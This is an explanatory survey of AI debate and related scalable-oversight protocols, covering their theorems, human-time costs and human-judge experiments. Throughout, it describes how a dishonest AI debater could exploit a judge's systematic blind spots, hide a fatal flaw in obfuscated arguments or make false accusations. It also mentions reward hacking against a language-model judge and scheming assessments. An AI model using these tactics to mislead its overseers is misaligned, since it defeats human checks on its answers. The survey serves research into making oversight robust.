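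*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a study that would test human judgment more directly. One group would review a whole claim, a second would check separate pieces of it against fixed evidence, and a third would check the pieces but could ask for more evidence. All three groups would have the same total time, including the time spent choosing what to check. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of splitting the claim. The researchers would also count how often people rejected true claims, since a group could accept fewer false claims just by being more suspicious of all claims.

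## How a single final judgment can go wrong

Mistakes have fewer chances to add up in a debate because the human settles only one dispute. Suppose the judge of the firm's accounts always checks the sums correctly but misreads one ledger in 20, at random. The verdict is then right 95% of the time, whether the firm has 64 ledgers or 4,096. If three such judges voted, the majority would be right 99.3% of the time.

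These figures hold only if nobody can predict the mistakes. Suppose instead that each ledger has a 5% chance of being one that the judge always gets wrong. The judge is still right about 95% of ledgers on average, but the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 64 is about 96% (1 − 0.95⁶⁴), and a dishonest debater needs only one such ledger. If Alice reports the true profit, Bob can dispute a true ledger that the judge will reject. If Alice wants to report a false profit, she can put the extra 0.3 million in a ledger where the judge won't notice it, and Bob will lose even if he leads the judge to that ledger.

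Predictable mistakes also become more dangerous as the tree grows. A judge who is wrong about one ledger in 1,000 has a 6% chance of misjudging at least one of 64 ledgers, but a 98% chance of misjudging at least one of 4,096.

A debater can exploit the judge's blind spots only if it can tell where they are. The case for a single verdict assumes that debaters can predict the judge, and if they have learned from thousands of verdicts which true claims win, they have probably also learned which false ones do.

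Human judges' mistakes seem to follow patterns that a debater could learn. In their detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues found that judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other factors, such as motive. A debater with a weak case could therefore try to keep the argument on motive. But attending to physical evidence may not have caused the better verdicts, since careful readers may mention it more often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, also warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight.

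### Blind spots and juries

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats a debate as a shortcut through a much longer procedure that would consult people at every leaf of the debate tree. Human mistakes are then wrong answers at the leaves. How much harm they do depends on the design of the longer procedure, including whether it uses counterarguments, when it consults people and how the judges learn their task. Irving thinks changes to the protocol can solve part of the problem.

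The model depends on an assumed error rate, ε. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked Irving how anyone would choose its value. The accounts example shows why this is difficult. Someone who tested the judge on randomly chosen ledgers would measure an error rate of 5%, but the judge could be wrong about nearly every ledger that a dishonest debater chose to dispute.

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (June 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata address the same weakness. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce the danger.

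Diversity among judges could greatly reduce the chance of error. If each judge has a 5% blind spot and these are independent, the chance that at least one of the 64 ledgers fools a majority falls from 96% with one judge to 37% with three, 7% with five, and about 0.2% with nine. If all the judges have the same blind spot, the chance stays at 96% however many of them vote.

Real juries fall in between. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine language models agreed on 319 items and were correct on 90.9% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been correct on 99.99%. A dishonest debater facing this jury would look for the remaining 9%, where the unanimous verdict is wrong.

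### Flaws that neither debater can find

A debate can also fail even when the judge makes no mistakes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault, and there are too many steps to search.

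Suppose Bob knows from the firm's bank balance that it can't have earned 10.0 million. One of the 64 ledgers must be false, but neither he nor Alice has had time to check the receipts. Bob has to dispute something, so he picks a region, an office and a ledger at random. He reaches the false ledger 1 time in 64. The other 63 times, the judge finds a ledger that matches its receipts and rules for Alice.

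The judge would find a matching ledger 100% of the time if Alice's report were true and 98.4% of the time if it were false. A judge who gave the report a 50% chance of being true should therefore raise that to only 50.4% after seeing a matching ledger. But if Bob knows where any false ledger is, a matching ledger shows that the whole report is true.

To have a 95% chance of finding the false ledger, the judge would have to open 61 of the 64, so the debate would save the judge almost no work. Training on the verdicts would also reward false reports, because Alice would win with one 63 times in 64.

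Bob could offer the bank balance as an argument of his own. But Alice can reply that his argument has a mistake somewhere too, although she can't say where. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this symmetry with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater says a quick test shows the number isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but knowing which one would help to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

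They don't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in a short proof about the test would be easy to find, but a missing factor would not. The judge could then treat the failure to find a mistake as good evidence for the proof but poor evidence for the other argument.

They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters and judges on physics questions, such as one about a melting iceberg. They could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and these looked much like honest arguments, which were also long and depended on many steps. They partly wrote out two honest arguments, and less than half of each tree contained about 30 claims. The debaters' probabilities for the smallest claims differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side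 with the honest debater.

### How to hide a flaw without knowing where it is

To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater, Alice, needs only subclaims that might be true. She picks a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims both that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. If *A* is false, her first claim is wrong, and if *A* is true, her second is wrong, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Exactly one of the two claims is wrong, and finding out which requires knowing whether *A* is true.

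She can defend each claim the same way, with a new uncertain statement. Two rounds produce four claims and ten rounds produce 1,024, with exactly one wrong claim in each case. The chance that any particular claim is the wrong one halves with each round. The method is less exact in ordinary language, but Barnes and Christiano describe a similar one, in which a debater chooses a relevant subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports her answer.

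The 2018 theorem avoids this problem only by assuming unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, debate can reliably settle only questions in MA, the class of questions whose answers have a proof that a fast computer with access to random numbers can check. Researchers generally expect this class to be much smaller than PSPACE.

They think people can still trust two kinds of argument. One is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw. The other has a wrong conclusion only if many of its steps are wrong, in which case a random search would soon find one. They doubt that such arguments can justify many important decisions. An expert may be 90% sure of an answer after years of seeing similar cases, yet have no argument that a layperson could check step by step.

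### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation because Alice has to write out her whole argument. Bob can then redo the steps in order and point to the first wrong one. The verifier checks that step with the human's help. For the accounts, Alice would have to show how she got all 64 ledger figures from the receipts, and Bob would go through them all.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to *T* log *T* to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The guarantee also holds when human judgments vary from one occasion to the next, as long as the computation is not too sensitive to small changes in how often people say yes.

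This works only if the whole argument is short enough to write out. An AI system may reach an answer through a short calculation that people can't follow, while the version they could follow is far longer. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), that version can be too long for the system to produce. If its length grew with the cube of the number of steps in the system's calculation, for instance, a 10,000-step calculation would require a trillion-step argument. The debaters would then have to return to exploring only a small part of the argument, which brings back the problem of finding the flaw.

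### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, doesn't require Bob to say where the flaw is. Alice is the prover, who splits up claims, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each piece is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
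2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the last three steps on that subclaim, and on the next, until they reach one that the human can judge.

Alice earns points for showing that Bob is wrong, and Bob loses whatever she gains. At each level, a trusted random process draws true-or-false answers to the subclaims from Bob's probabilities and combines them into an answer to the larger claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. Otherwise, she loses it. At the last level, the human's verdict replaces the random draw. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if an answer drawn from Bob's first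 probability matches hers.

To keep the numbers simple, we can treat the 64 ledgers in the earlier example of obfuscated accounts as a single split. Bob knows that exactly one ledger is false. He gives the reported profit a probability of 0 and each ledger a probability of 63/64. Alice picks a ledger at random and says that his probability is too low. She gains 1/64 if the ledger is true, which happens 63 times in 64, and loses 63/64 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, even though nobody has found the false ledger.

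This works only if Alice doesn't know which ledger is false either. If she did, she could pick it, say that Bob's probability was too high, and gain 63/64. The theorem therefore gives Bob somewhat more computing power than Alice and lets him consult her strategy while working out his probabilities.

Now suppose the report is true and Alice knows it, but Bob gives the same probabilities. She can pick any ledger, say his probability for it is too low, and always gain 1/64. True reports do better than false ones, but only slightly, because one wrong ledger out of 64 is enough to change the profit.

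### The stability condition and the theorem

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ (rho). A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most

ρε

This must hold for every ε and every way the errors could depend on one another. If one randomly chosen ledger out of 64 is false, each ledger is wrong with probability 1/64, but the total is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 64. If a claim needs the support of most papers in a field and two thirds support it, ρ is only about 4, however many papers there are.

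An early version of the proof failed because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others). Three of the researchers found the error and fixed it in a July 2026 revision, which uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

The corrected theorem has two parts. The first concerns an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and whose way of splitting the question is ρ-stable. For a tree of depth *d*, her average reward is at least

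1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level down, so that when Bob is finally caught in an inconsistency, or contradicted by the human, Alice gains more than she has lost so far.

The second part concerns any strategy that Alice might use, honest or not. It shows that some Bob can keep her average reward at or below

P(Alice's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where P is the probability over the questions in training, and η (eta) is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. The less often Alice is right, the lower this limit. If training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, she will therefore answer nearly all questions correctly, provided that the conditions of the first part almost always hold.

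The second part doesn't require stability, so a dishonest Alice can't gain by making her argument delicate. But an honest argument can be delicate for good reasons, and Alice may then lose even though she knows it is right. Mathematical proofs, for example, often depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

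Two further limits matter for training. Bob's computation grows in proportion to *q*2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split, so each extra subclaim makes it more than eight times as large. The proof also shows that a good enough Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. It starts with uniform probabilities and corrects them whenever Alice could tell them from the truth, and in practice making those corrections would require already knowing the truth.

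Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both debaters. They used a 1-billion-parameter model and questions about long passages, and larger language models replaced the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover barely changed from the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also did not clearly learn.

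Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn in training, rather than to the size of the models. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because all the models were small and the debates were shallow. They also didn't test arguments with hidden flaws. The results show that the method is hard to get working, but not whether it would prevent obfuscation if it did work.

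### Sampling according to sensitivity

In the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, Bob draws a subclaim at random unless he can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive. This protocol handles the same class of problems without requiring Bob to give probabilities.

Bob chooses the odds by giving each subclaim a weight. He makes the sum of the weights as small as he can while ensuring that any set of errors that would reverse Alice's conclusion has total weight at least 1. That smallest sum is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. Bob then picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers have total weight at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

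If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority, at least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the result. Bob therefore gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the weights add up to about 3.9. For the 64 ledgers, each weight has to be 1, so the weights add up to 64.

Over *d* levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. This guarantee holds for every question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Each debater also does best by following the protocol honestly, whatever the other does, which should make training easier. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

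Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better under their assumptions. Finding a flaw reliably takes a number of human judgments proportional to ρᵈ, even if Bob is honest and can see the entire tree. This number includes every judgment Bob needs to find the flaw, so the result doesn't apply to the original dispute over the accounts, in which he already knew where the flaw was.

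The protocol requires that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim. It also treats human judgment as a black box, so the debaters can learn what a person would decide only by asking. Some of the most powerful methods for checking computations examine the code of the procedure that makes each decision. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, but they leave open whether a smaller change to the black-box assumption would help.

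Most importantly, both protocols define the right answer to a leaf as whatever the human says, so they don't protect against a judge with blind spots. If the designers picked the ledger at random instead of letting Bob choose it, an honest Alice would lose only 5% of the time, because Bob couldn't steer the judge to a ledger that the judge misreads. But a dishonest Alice could still put the false figure in such a ledger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems that future protocols have to address.

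### Which failures carry over to a hierarchy

Blind spots also matter when people give feedback at every level, because training an assistant on human ratings rewards it for producing whatever people rate too highly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a similar effect with a language model as the judge. A single model trained on the judge's rewards for mathematics problems learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training two models to debate reduced the problem, so an opponent can correct some of the errors that a lone assistant would exploit.

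However, an assistant in a hierarchy usually can't choose which items the human sees. If the designers pick four ledgers at random for the human to rate, the chance that the human misjudges at least one is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴), compared with 96% when a debater can search all 64 for a blind spot. But the ledger assistant learns from any wrong rating and may repeat the mistake on similar ledgers.

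Hidden flaws are less of a problem if the assistants check every piece, because nobody has to know in advance which of the 64 ledgers is false. This doesn't work if the tree is too large to check in full or the assistants can't judge the smallest pieces. In a reply to a reader, Barnes explained that iterated amplification fails in much the same way when a question splits into subquestions that the model can't answer. People can't always tell such a tree from a sound one without working through all of it.

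In amplification, the person who splits the question has no reason to hide a flaw, so they would do so only by accident, unless the model took over choosing the subquestions. In recursive reward modeling, an agent could submit a plan with a long justification that the human's assistants can't fully check. If the human approves flawed plans like this, training will favor them, even if the agent hasn't detected the flaws.

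A hierarchy is less vulnerable to false accusations. In a debate, a dishonest Bob gains by insisting that a true report contains a mistake somewhere, and the judge may not be able to rule this out. The assistants described by Leike and colleagues are rewarded for helping the human evaluate the report, so they have no reason to do this unless the designers reward them for every fault they persuade the human to accept.

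## What each arrangement costs in human time

Human oversight takes time in two ways. People may check a particular answer, such as this year's profit, and they also produce the labels that train a system. A label is a single piece of human feedback, such as a rating or a verdict on a debate. If a judge can settle a debate in half an hour, checking one answer is quick, but judging 10,000 debates for training takes 5,000 hours.

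For debate, the total is the number of verdicts, *N*, times the minutes each one takes, *m*:

*N* × *m*

When people give feedback at every level, each level has its own number of labels and its own minutes per label:

*n*₁*m*₁ + *n*₂*m*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*m*ₖ

Here *n*₁ is the number of labels at the bottom level, *m*₁ is the number of minutes each label takes, and *k* is the number of levels. The formulas also give the human time needed to check one answer if *N* is 1 and each *n* counts only the items a person checks for that answer.

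The human time needed per answer can fall to zero once training is over. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, the debaters still argue when the model is in use, but no human judges them, and people trust the answer unless the opponent objects. The minutes per verdict still matter because the total human time in training is that figure times *N*.

### Random and adversarial paths through the ledgers

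Suppose it takes 30 minutes to check one of the firm's ledgers against its receipts and 2 minutes to check a sum. Checking all 64 ledgers and all 21 sums takes 1,962 minutes, or about 33 hours. A judge who follows a dispute down to one ledger checks three sums and that ledger, which takes 36 minutes.

Following one path would take the same 36 minutes if the judge picked the region, office and ledger at random, but it would find a single false ledger only 1 time in 64. A challenger who knows where the false ledger is leads the judge to it every time. Without that knowledge, a judge who wanted a 95% chance of finding it would have to open 61 ledgers, which would take more than 30 hours.

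If Bob knows which office is at fault but not which of its ledgers, the judge can check the three sums and all four ledgers in 126 minutes. If Bob knows only the region, the judge has to open 16 ledgers, which takes over eight hours.

The difference grows with depth. With three more splits, a full check would take about 2,094 hours, roughly a working year, while checking one path would take 42 minutes. A path chosen at random would then reach the false ledger 1 time in 4,096.

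The level-anchored human spent 134 minutes rating 11 items, four at 30 minutes each and seven at 2 minutes each. That time goes toward training assistants that will check other ledgers later, although four ratings would be far too few to train one.

### Debate query complexity

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures how much a judge has to read by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, however the dishonest debater argues. The judge can inspect bits of the problem as well as bits of the transcript. Only inspected bits count, so the transcript can be very long.

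The problem is a yes-or-no question about an input of *n* bits. The main theorem is that the questions a judge can settle with O(log *n*) queries, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log *n* (base 2), are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer a polynomial-length hint that may depend on the input's length but not its content. These are also exactly the problems that debate can settle efficiently at all. Doubling the input's length raises the limit on queries by only a fixed number.

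The reason is easiest to see for a circuit, which breaks a computation into gates that each turn two bits into one. If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge needs at most

log(*s*) + 3

queries, which is about 23 for a million gates. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log(*s*) bits, and then Alice's values for its output and its two inputs, which takes three more.

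If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, because correct gates would have given the correct answer. Bob can find a wrong gate by doing the computation himself.

Following a dispute back through the circuit one gate at a time, as in the argument about profits, can take many more queries, up to the circuit's depth plus one. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the maximum is 1,001 queries instead of 23.

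The proof of the general theorem applies the same method to the judge. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to decide who won, and Bob points to a step that is wrong. The judge checks that step instead of thinking through the whole debate.

No judge can do much better than this when the answer depends on every bit of the input, as when the question is whether the number of ones is even. A judge who makes ℓ queries, choosing each in light of the earlier answers, can consult fewer than 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates. Every bit of the input must be among them, so ℓ must be more than log *n*. A judge who chooses queries at random and may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log(*n*) − 3 queries.

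The paper's lower bound for an input of a million bits is around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. The upper bound is also small, at 43 queries if the judge's reasoning takes a circuit of *n*² gates and 63 if it takes *n*³, where *n* is the number of bits in the input.

A more serious limitation is that Alice can write out the judge's reasoning only if it is a fixed procedure that both debaters know. Nobody can write out a person's deliberation as a circuit. The researchers' open problems include judges whose workings are hidden and questions that need human value judgments. The researchers also assume debaters with unlimited computing power and leave open whether the logarithmic bound holds without it.

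### Counting human judgments instead of bits

The protocols that deal with hidden flaws consult human judgment, so the table compares how many judgments each one requires for a tree of depth *d*. Here ρ measures how sensitive each step of the argument is to errors in its parts.

| Protocol | Human judgments per run | Runs needed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate with an informed opponent | One smallest piece, plus one combining step per level | One | The opponent can locate the flaw |
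| Doubly-efficient debate, if judgments never vary | A fixed number, as low as one | One | Alice writes out the whole argument |
| Doubly-efficient debate, if judgments vary | Proportional to *K*² | Dozens for 95% reliability | The result is not too sensitive to small shifts in opinion |
| Prover-estimator debate | One | On the order of ρᵈ for a useful training signal | Alice has a stable argument |
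| Li and colleagues' protocol | One | On the order of ρᵈ, times log *n* for near certainty | Alice has an argument of low sensitivity |

A fixed number of human judgments can still be large, because when people disagree about a point, doubly-efficient debate has to estimate what share of them would say yes. Suppose a review of research on caffeine and learning leaves out one study, and Alice says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If Bob objects, the verifier asks human raters and compares their answers with her figure.

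The number of raters doesn't depend on the length of the review, but it grows with the square of *K*, which measures how much the final result can move when such shares shift slightly. With *K* equal to 1, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula gives about 20 million judgments. Proofs like this one often use far larger constants than practice would require, but even by ordinary statistics, estimating a share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence can take 385 raters. At 30 minutes each, that is over 190 hours for one disputed study. One run guarantees only a 60% chance of the right verdict, so the verifier has to repeat the process and take the majority verdict.

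For the other two protocols, human time depends mostly on the number of runs. Suppose a claim depends on a majority of 99 papers, each paper's reliability on a majority of 99 findings, and each finding on a majority of 99 measurements. Judging all 970,299 measurements at 30 minutes each would take about 485,000 hours. Without a rule against sensitive arguments, Alice could say at each level that exactly 50 of the 99 pieces support her, when one of those 50 does not. Choosing one of the 50 at random at each of the three levels would then find the flaw 1 time in 125,000. If she has to claim two-thirds support at each level, ρ is about 4, and a run catches a false answer at least 1 time in 64.

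Catching it with 95% probability then takes 191 runs, or about 96 hours. Li and colleagues' lower bound implies that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box must consult it at least 58 times to be 95% reliable on such a tree.

Doubly-efficient debate requires only one answer from a human, but the bound also includes Bob's questions about human judgment. In practice, he would answer most of them from what he had learned about people during training, which takes computation rather than human time. Li and colleagues note that applying doubly-efficient debate to the full tree takes time proportional to its number of leaves, *q*ᵈ. A model might get through a million leaves, but a tree that splits into 99 pieces at each of six levels would have nearly a trillion.

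None of this reduces the human time needed to check the firm's accounts when Bob doesn't know which ledger is false, because ρᵈ is then 64, the number of ledgers.

Training in prover-estimator debate may also need more verdicts than the table shows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so that she learns against an opponent who has adapted to her. If each update uses fresh human judgments, and Bob gets five updates for each one to Alice, each step of her training would need six times as many verdicts as a single update.

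### How long one query takes

The number of queries is a poor measure of human time because some queries take much longer to answer than others. Bob can identify one of 64 ledgers with six bits, which the judge reads in a second. Checking whether that ledger is false gives the judge only one more bit but takes half an hour.

Some final questions are quick to judge. In the software example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge looks up which version of a library is installed. A few sentences from a contract are also quick to read, but their meaning may depend on definitions many pages earlier, and judging it may take a lawyer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that companies and governments have lost millions because of misplaced commas. Their theorem allows for long questions, because the verifier's running time grows with question length. But a person still has to read 80 pages of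 definitions if a fair question about one sentence has to include them.

Other questions are short but hard. Bowkis and colleagues describe an assessment of whether a new AI agent is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. One subtask is to decide the relevance of an experiment on a different model that researchers had deliberately given a similar fault. Even with the assessment split up, this subtask is still difficult, because an expert may need to read the experiment closely and judge how far its results carry over. A mistaken judgment could invalidate any assessment that relies on it.

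One verdict may also take several people's time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, weighted voting was the most accurate way to combine several human judges' verdicts, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. If the last question in a dispute took each expert eight hours and five experts had to vote on it, that question would take 40 hours of expert time, more than the full check of the firm's accounts.

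Hard questions make the alternatives slower too. If each of the 64 smallest pieces took eight hours to judge, judging them all would take 512 hours, so following one path would still save a great deal of time. But debaters don't dispute pieces at random. Suppose 63 ledgers take 30 minutes each and one, full of foreign contracts, takes 10 hours. When designers pick ledgers at random for a human to rate, each takes about 39 minutes on average. In a debate, a dishonest Alice has good reason to put the false figure in the slow ledger, where a hurried judge is most likely to miss it, so the disputes that matter would tend to take 10 hours.

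### How many labels a deeper hierarchy needs

Suppose training needs 1,000 verdicts in a debate, or 1,000 labels at each of the four levels in a hierarchy. With the original ledger times, both take 600 hours, because a path through the accounts contains one item from each level. The hierarchy's 4,000 labels are each about a particular item, while a debate verdict records only who won. The debaters may therefore need more than 1,000 verdicts to learn which of their choices mattered, but query counts can't be used to estimate how many.

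The designers of a hierarchy can also collect fewer ratings at the level that takes the most human time. With 200 ledger ratings instead of 1,000, the total falls to 200 hours. A debate that goes all the way down, by contrast, always ends with a ledger.

If each level needs the same number of labels, the total grows in proportion to the number of levels, even though the tree grows exponentially. Three more splits would multiply the number of ledgers by 64 but raise labeling time only from 600 to 700 hours.

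That assumption is optimistic, because a deeper hierarchy may need more accurate assistants. Suppose errors from different levels add up, and halving the error at one level takes four times as many labels. Keeping the total error the same while going from four levels to seven would then require about three times as many labels at every level, bringing the total time to about 2,140 hours.

Labels can also go out of date. In iterated amplification, the model that imitates the human must predict how a person would use *X*'s answers, which change as *X* learns. Christiano and colleagues therefore keep updating the imitator throughout training. Wu and colleagues delayed higher-level tasks, partly to save human time.

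Leike and colleagues leave open whether people can provide enough feedback on a realistic budget. They think an agent that already understands ideas such as fairness and cooperation might need much less feedback. But searching for weaknesses in a reward model and having the user review each one could require more data than anyone can afford. They estimate that annotating about 500,000 hours of existing films would cost around $50 million, assuming ten hours of work per hour of film and pay of $10 per hour of work.

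### Sharing one model across levels

The formula for a hierarchy assumes that each level needs its own labels. If the same model handles every level and what it learns at one carries over to the others, a single pool of labels may be enough. Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for passages and for the level above, found that a single model worked better, and then used one for all levels.

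Sharing also helped in the 2018 amplification experiment, where one imitator learned to split questions at every depth. In the shuffling task, for example, the same halving rule works for 60 shuffles as for six. The experiment used 6,000 to 24,000 responses per task, which would have taken a person 200 to 800 hours at two minutes each. Labeling even 10 million examples directly at the same speed would have taken over 330,000 hours. Realistic tasks would probably need many more human responses.

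One assistant could check all three kinds of sum, but this would only reduce the labeling time for the firm's profit from 600 hours to about 533. Most of the time goes to comparing ledgers with receipts, which is a different skill.

The potential saving is larger when the question is whether the firm is well run. If each judgment takes a person an hour, collecting 1,000 labels each for offices, regions and the whole firm would take 3,000 hours, while a single shared pool of 1,000 labels would take 1,000 hours. Whether one pool is enough depends on how similar the judgments are at the three levels. An assistant trained on office ratings may recognize high staff turnover in a region, but it can't learn from those ratings whether four sound offices are competing for the same customers.

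## How well people judge at the end of a debate

The calculations about the firm's accounts used assumed figures for how often a judge is right. Several experiments have measured how often human judges are right. In most of them, the judge read a short debate in full and then chose between two answers, one of which the researchers knew to be correct.

### Debates about a hidden story

Early results were discouraging. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested people who had limited access to a long passage. Reading arguments for two answers, and then counter-arguments, did not make them more accurate.

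*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports more success with longer exchanges between skilled debaters. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read a science fiction story of about 6,300 tokens, but the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer to a question about the story, and the other a wrong one. Each could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software marked these quotations as genuine.

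After each round, the judge commented on the arguments, gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The human therefore influenced the exchange as well as deciding it, unlike the judge in the 2018 proposal. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. A judge who is 90% sure after two extra rounds scores about −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. The formula thus rewards people for stating their real confidence and for stopping when more argument is unlikely to help.

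Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. In a consultancy, the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer with no opponent and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed less of the story, 3.5% against 5.8%. The average judge scored −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Stopping at once with a guess of 50% would have scored better than the consultancy average.

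Debate judges were also better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. The average gap was 11 percentage points in debates and 17 in consultancies. But when debate judges were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

Some of the mistakes look avoidable. In a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. Stronger debaters should make that mistake less often, but they would also defend wrong answers better.

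When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, with judges answering correctly in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges of its consultancies were more accurate when it defended a wrong answer than when it defended the right one. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reported that other researchers had since prompted AI models to debate well, and that human judges again did better with debate than with consultancy.

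### Why a hidden text makes an easier test

In these experiments, the judge lacks only information, and a debater can supply it in a sentence. If the question is whether a character betrayed a friend, one quotation that any fluent reader can understand may settle it. But someone who knows no nuclear physics may not understand the decisive step in a reactor design even after a debater points to it. The verified quotations also prevent debaters from inventing evidence, and debaters rarely had to change a judge's mind, because in 91% of the debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%.

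*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly argues that debate can succeed with hidden passages because it brings out evidence from them. Debate had smaller advantages over consultancy in later experiments in mathematics, programming and logic, with AI models as judges. Michael mentioned that Google DeepMind had found no benefit on science and general knowledge questions without a hidden text, again with a weaker model as the judge.

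Consultancy is also a weak baseline because it forces the adviser to defend a falsehood half the time. An ordinary AI assistant would more often give its best answer. Recchia and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result. Outperforming consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate is better than advice from a mostly honest assistant.

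### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The judges first said whether a claim was true (for example, that cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks). They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds of debate or a single copy in a consultancy, and answered again.

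Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The gain from debate amounts to one extra correct answer for every 14 or 15 sessions, or roughly 2 hours and 40 minutes of judging at about 11 minutes per session. Debate had a clear advantage over consultancy only for people with mainstream views.

An opponent seems to help largely by stopping people from giving up correct answers. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Debate also improved the judges' Brier score (the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better), which was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the debate judges did only slightly better than that and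 the consultancy judges did worse.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published by Carro and colleagues in October 2026, reports an experiment with 507 human judges. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. Each judge first said whether a development had happened, then chose between two statements on a narrower question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading one debate about the narrower question, most judges answered it again.

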